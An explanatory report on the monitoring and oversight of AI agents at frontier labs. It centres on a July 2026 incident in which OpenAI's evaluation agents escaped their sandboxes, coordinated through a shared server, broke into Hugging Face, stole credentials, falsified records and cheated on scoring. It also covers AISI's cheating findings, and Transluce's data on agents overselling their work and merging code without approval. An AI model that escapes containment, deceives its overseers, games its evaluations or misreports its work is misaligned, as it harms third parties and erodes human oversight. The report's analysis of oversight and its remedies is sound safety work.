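OpenAI has published findings from the first five months of a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and two specialist teams reviewed them. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

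OpenAI also checked the monitor against reports that employees made through other channels. The monitor had flagged every interaction they reported, and it found further incidents they had not reported. This comparison is better evidence than a count of alerts because it could have revealed misses, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases, the monitor could have flagged them all and still have a miss rate of up to about 15%, by the same 3/n rule as for clean tests. Employees also tend to report conspicuous problems. Both they and the monitor are likely to miss a subtle one, such as an agent rounding sums the wrong way.

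The count covers only internal coding work. The OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

This monitor checked runs after the fact, and OpenAI hoped that a shorter delay would eventually let it check actions before they took effect. A later system addresses the delay between a halt order and the stop. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that this central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. The company introduced stricter controls after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident also led it to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

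The 35 seconds start when the order to stop is given, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand an alert, the full response takes 10 minutes and 35 seconds, and an instant halt would shorten it by about 6%. The control matters more when software gives the order, because nobody has to read an alert first.

### What METR found at four developers

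METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot outside assessment of the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered detailed questionnaires on its use of AI and its monitoring.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents that would run without human knowledge. The monitoring weaknesses that make such misconduct possible also affect honest agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that David Rein, a METR researcher who tested Anthropic's defences from inside, found agents with overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that no monitor covered, and monitors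 that were easy to persuade. He also found that models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage. An honest mistake in an unmonitored job goes unseen just as misconduct does, even if the agent has no skill at evasion.

80,000 Hours recorded its discussion of these findings in May, and Anthropic reported 100% coverage for August. Anthropic may have closed the gaps by then, or it may have counted only actions on systems already connected to a monitor. An outsider could settle this by comparing a full list of the company's cloud jobs with the monitor's list.

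The report also had a selection problem, because a company could withdraw at any point before publication and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. All four companies it named were therefore willing to have it published. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### Code review when output doubles

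The most detailed record of human review comes from a company that buys AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) within a year. The firm provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

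The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were contributing code. The table applies the changing review rates to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

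| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one automated review | 19 | 260 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. The number of reviewers grew by half, and each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the firm also began to let some changes through on automated approval.

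A stable revert rate is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of fixing the fault. If the firm's code rounded some sums wrongly, an accountant might find the error months later, and an engineer would correct the line without a revert. Less review also means fewer people know the code well enough to notice faults. The study describes reverts as a short-term measure that misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

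He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. That might mean that AI-written code has more faults, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which without the firm's list of reported faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline.

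### Whether other records agree

Several other records from 2026 also show human review declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for those without. Some pull requests without traces probably also contained AI-written code, because developers can leave the traces out.

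Records conflict on whether AI-written code takes longer to review. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting for reviewers, not making repairs. *On Autopilot? (2026)*, a study of open-source projects, finds that changes people wrote with AI closed faster than others, and most closed without explicit review. The two findings are compatible if AI-written code waits when a person has to read it and moves quickly when nobody does. Average review time is therefore a poor measure of oversight, because it also falls when fewer changes are read.

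None of these studies counted defects directly, but the research organisation Transluce looked for a related problem in transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, in which the agent made its work appear more complete or better checked than it was. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. In 1.9% of sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission, for instance by merging code that nobody had approved.

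In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Different users, tasks and models could all contribute to the gap, so neither pair of figures is a general failure rate. The researchers designed the judges mainly to avoid false accusations in severe cases, so the judges probably missed some real ones. If the software company's two hundred agents each finished one session a day, the higher rate would still mean three or four badly oversold results a day.

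All of these cases were visible in the transcript. The agent wrote about deleting a test, so Zhang's judges could see that it had done so. Such judges will have less evidence from models that write less reasoning.

### What chat logs capture

An assistant's logs are much more complete. A conversation with the billing assistant contains the customer's question, the answer and any complaint that follows, so a company can analyse thousands of them to find which questions cause trouble. Anthropic (2026) does this on a large scale for its Economic Index, which covers consumers' conversations with Claude and businesses' use of the API. To protect users' privacy, an AI system summarises and groups the records.

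Such analysis can check whether test results hold in ordinary use. The index found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, as it does in METR's tests. This finding, which comes from tasks that users brought themselves, supports the general shape of METR's curve.

But a log records only the conversation. If the billing assistant quotes the wrong tariff and the customer believes it, the exchange looks like a success until someone at the company checks the answer against its accounts.

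When an agent does the work, much more of the outcome is outside the conversation. For the payment migration, the log might contain a request, a four-day gap and a positive summary, while the rounding error is in a database that the model's developer never sees. The developer has the individual tool calls, but Anthropic reports that it can't reliably link separate API requests into one session. The customer has the database and its own logs, but not the records of other customers whose agents made the same mistake. Neither can see the whole failure alone, and this problem grows as more of the work moves from conversations into tools and files.

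### What evaluators inside a company can check

Most of these figures come from companies that chose what to measure and when to publish. A company can leave out an embarrassing number, and outsiders can't tell whether the numbers it does publish were counted carefully or generously. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

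METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, conducted between August and October, illustrates some limits of outside evaluation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic provided the data. METR explains that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

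Despite these limits, the evaluators' access is useful for oversight because they can test a monitor instead of reading about it. METR has done this at OpenAI and Anthropic by trying to get past the monitors on their internal agents. According to the Korean summary of Anthropic's measures, outsiders who want to verify the oversight figures would need a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitor. The detection rate matters more for honest agents, which make mistakes but don't try to evade the monitor.

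Evaluators can estimate how many failures go unnoticed by planting realistic errors in ordinary runs without telling the monitoring team. If they planted 300 and the monitor caught 270, its miss rate for errors of that kind would be about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. Publishing that figure wouldn't reveal how the company builds its models, so the company would find it hard to justify redacting it as a trade secret.

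## What incidents show about detection and investigation

Unlike planted errors, incidents test a monitor under conditions that nobody chose. The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the exercises in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could download software from a shared internal server called Artifactory. They used that server to leave one another messages and eventually to reach the internet. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased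 research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Ten weeks from the first note to attribution

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The notes in May came from agents in training runs. The main incident ran from 7 to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | No recorded response |
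| 26 May | They reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Their traffic crashed the server | Responders rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and started a new message board | No recorded response |
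| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut them off |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | They took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible |

The delay before the 19 July alert was 68 days counting from the first note, or just over eight days counting from when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

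Hugging Face noticed much sooner, within about two days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort the company's security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. But the company didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, as a developer and its customer do when an agent's work goes wrong.

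### Signals that reached the wrong people

In late May, a team noticed the message board and the internet access, the two main elements of the later attack. But the leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff still advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reason, but a plausible one is that the alert seemed innocent because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack.

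On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, removed a shared password and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. These steps repaired the server but did not change the agents' behaviour. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In most cases, OpenAI failed to act. People saw each warning and understood part of what it meant, so more alerts would not have helped unless someone had also connected them.

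OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The agents with the fewest safeguards therefore had less monitoring than the company's coding agents.

### What happened between the alert and the halt

Over a weekend, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

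Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came after a security tool raised the alert on 19 July. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for that security tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account.

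OpenAI now aims to notify staff of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these rules had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the passwords. OpenAI's later 35-second halt would probably have saved little by itself.

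### Ten thousand novels in six days

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, roughly 550 an hour on average. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

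The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the volume of text at about 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read it.

They therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The computing, which OpenAI provided free, would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, or about $300 per transcript. At the $50 an hour that METR pays its human testers, the same money would have bought about a tenth of the reading time needed.

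OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. But people still had to read what the AI analysts wrote, which came to well over a thousand pages. The analysts searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and the investigators had little time to use the results of three of those searches.

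The investigators' most valuable check was for missing evidence. Without it, they might have mistaken about a third of the incident for the whole. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Most of the messages about the attack came from agents outside the set. OpenAI repeated the test, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action.

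Hugging Face had an easier job than Wijk and colleagues because it only needed to know what the attackers had done. Its AI analysts went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when it would have expected the work to take days. Wijk and colleagues also wanted to know why the agents had acted as they did, so they had to read the agents' reasoning.

Both teams first had to find a model that would process the evidence. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A company that plans to use AI in investigations should check before an incident whether the models will process its logs.

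### Where the AI analysts went wrong

Some of the errors were ordinary. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice these errors. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes.

Other errors came from reading the agents too charitably. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analyst review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the other agents were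 planning the attack.

The same tendency would also cause errors when agents are honest. If a coding agent confidently but mistakenly reports that it has handled refunds, an analyst that adopts its point of view will repeat the mistake. People did much the same in the experiment where a checklist reproduced the agent's own claims.

The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves and rewrote their instructions to the analysts, which helped somewhat. They could check facts more firmly, such as when actions happened. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysts estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, but the test favoured stretches with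 many known times. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

Judgments such as whether an account is too kind can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Someone has to read the passage in context, which the investigators often couldn't do. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

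OpenAI also set limits on their work. They could not query the research model, and their remit excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The account of the missed signals therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

### How much concealment mattered

The agents also altered records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

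These alterations probably did little to delay detection. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would score their work, and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. They had left readable notes on a company server since May, and their chains of thought discussed the hacking openly. OpenAI was slow to detect the hacking because no AI monitor read those chains of thought and because staff did not connect what they had seen.

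Errors by agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could go undetected because of the same gaps. For example, one of the software company's coding agents might leave a note on a shared server saying that sums should be rounded down, and other agents might find and follow it. Each transcript would look sensible, and the mistake would be obvious only to someone who saw how it spread. The billing assistant has nowhere to leave such a note, so its errors stay within one conversation unless they come from the model itself.

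Concealment matters more for investigating an incident than for detecting it. Investigators who can't trust a record need a second one to compare it with. The false entries that investigators found were small and obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

### An impossible task at the UK institute

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a much smaller case. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but did no damage and leaked nothing.

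The institute doesn't say how quickly its alert came, but the alert was a response to an attempted attack, whereas OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. The most likely reason is that the institute's model targeted systems the institute itself guarded, and an attack on those from outside has no innocent explanation. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came only when its agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Security alarms mainly protect whoever installed them, so if the institute's model had targeted a third party, the institute might have found out much later. The institute also had only one agent to trace, not hundreds.

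Such alarms also have fewer signals to detect when a test allows internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, which the institute reported on 4 August. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions on live systems.

Impossible tasks also played a large part at OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Before starting a test, evaluators can look for tasks that no model has ever solved, which takes far less effort than monitoring a thousand agents.

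### What cheating does to a score

AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute had an AI monitor label the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and checked the monitor against cases that people had found. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which suggests that training matters as well as ability. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimums.

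A successful cheat makes a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task without solving it. The scoring program checked only the flag, not how the agents had found it, so they could have passed tasks that nobody can solve. They kept going because they had read about a stricter version of the test and expected their method to be checked too. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check.

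Detecting the runs in which a model cheated does not fully correct its score. Suppose 100 runs include 50 honest successes, 30 failures and 20 cheats. The success rate is 70% if the cheats count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes them. None of these is clearly right, because nobody knows in how many of the 20 runs the model could have succeeded honestly.

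Cheating probably distorts results most on the hardest tasks, because models have the most reason to cheat on them and evaluators have the fewest of them. One undetected cheat on the longest task in a time-horizon suite could remove the upper limit on a model's estimated ability. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and warns that this delays them.

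Evaluators could include a few tasks they know to be impossible. Any success on these must be a cheat or a scoring error, so they would help measure how often cheating goes undetected. Given what happened in July, evaluators should try this only in a very secure sandbox.

### The incidents nobody has found

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Willison (2026) notes that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and that the earliest dated from April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not detected it.

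A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months. The final count came from a search of 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The known cases show what can happen, and one is enough to disprove the idea that a company will always stop its agents once an alert reaches the right people. But several came to light in the summer of 2026 because companies had started looking, so this handful of cases can't show how often such incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

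Known incidents are also a biased sample, because conspicuous ones are easier to find. OpenAI's agents crashed a server and attacked a company that had good detection, whereas an agent that quietly rounds sums the wrong way could go unnoticed. The average detection delay among known incidents is likely to be too short, since it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

The known cases may look worse than ordinary use because they come mostly from hacking tests with safeguards off, and some of OpenAI's agents were allowed far more reasoning than its customers get. In a preliminary test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

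### OpenAI's remedy and its critics

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever training or evaluation of its stronger models involves tools, and it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger automatic shutdowns. It is also building tighter sandboxes and training models to stop when a task is broken.

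OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false alarm rate. An alert also came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the test continue. The new rule on pausing addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor does.

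Some critics think the failure was more basic. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz blames a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as the models' misbehaviour, because OpenAI left the agents without human monitoring for days. This criticism is compatible with OpenAI's remedy.

Others doubt that the remedy is enough. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, as saying that no lab has a robust solution. Perez wants the industry to have more time before it builds much more capable systems. The article also raises the concern that future agents will succeed in altering their logs, which could make an incident impossible to reconstruct. Albergotti concludes from the analysts' errors that using AI to watch AI falls short today, and that the necessary investment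 may require government support.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about stopping agents that hide nothing, because the delays in June and July came largely from decisions that a rule can change. Its argument about visibility is weaker because it depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their chains of thought and, when asked about it afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. A monitor that would have caught July's agents may also have less to read from newer models such as Astra.
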